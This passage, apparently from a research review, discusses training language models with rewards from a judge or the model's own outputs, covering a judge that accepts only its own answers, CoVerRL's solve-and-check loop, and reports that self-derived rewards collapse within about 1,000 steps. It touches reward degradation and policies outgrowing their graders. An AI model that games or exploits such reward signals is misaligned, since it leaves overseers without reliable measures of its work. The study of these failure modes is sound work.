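With this remedy, the judge accepts only answers that match its own, so it rejects every correct answer that it cannot find itself. The remedy worked here because the judge solved about 93% of the problems on its own, while the policy, without room to reason, solved only a fifth. The policy that Kenton and colleagues trained became more accurate than its judge, which would be hard to achieve with a judge of this kind. The remedy also needs answers that a program can compare, so it doesn't extend to proofs or essays.

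Information from outside the model can help even in small amounts. *CoVerRL* (2026) uses none. It has a single model alternate between solving and checking, using the majority answer as the label and the checker to filter out mistakes that the majority shares. Gupta and Joshi report that in one large study, rewards derived only from the model's own outputs eventually collapsed in every case, by about 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In one run that rewarded the majority answer, the reward's accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps. In another study they cite, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the trainer chose which problems to label, but not when the problems were picked at random.
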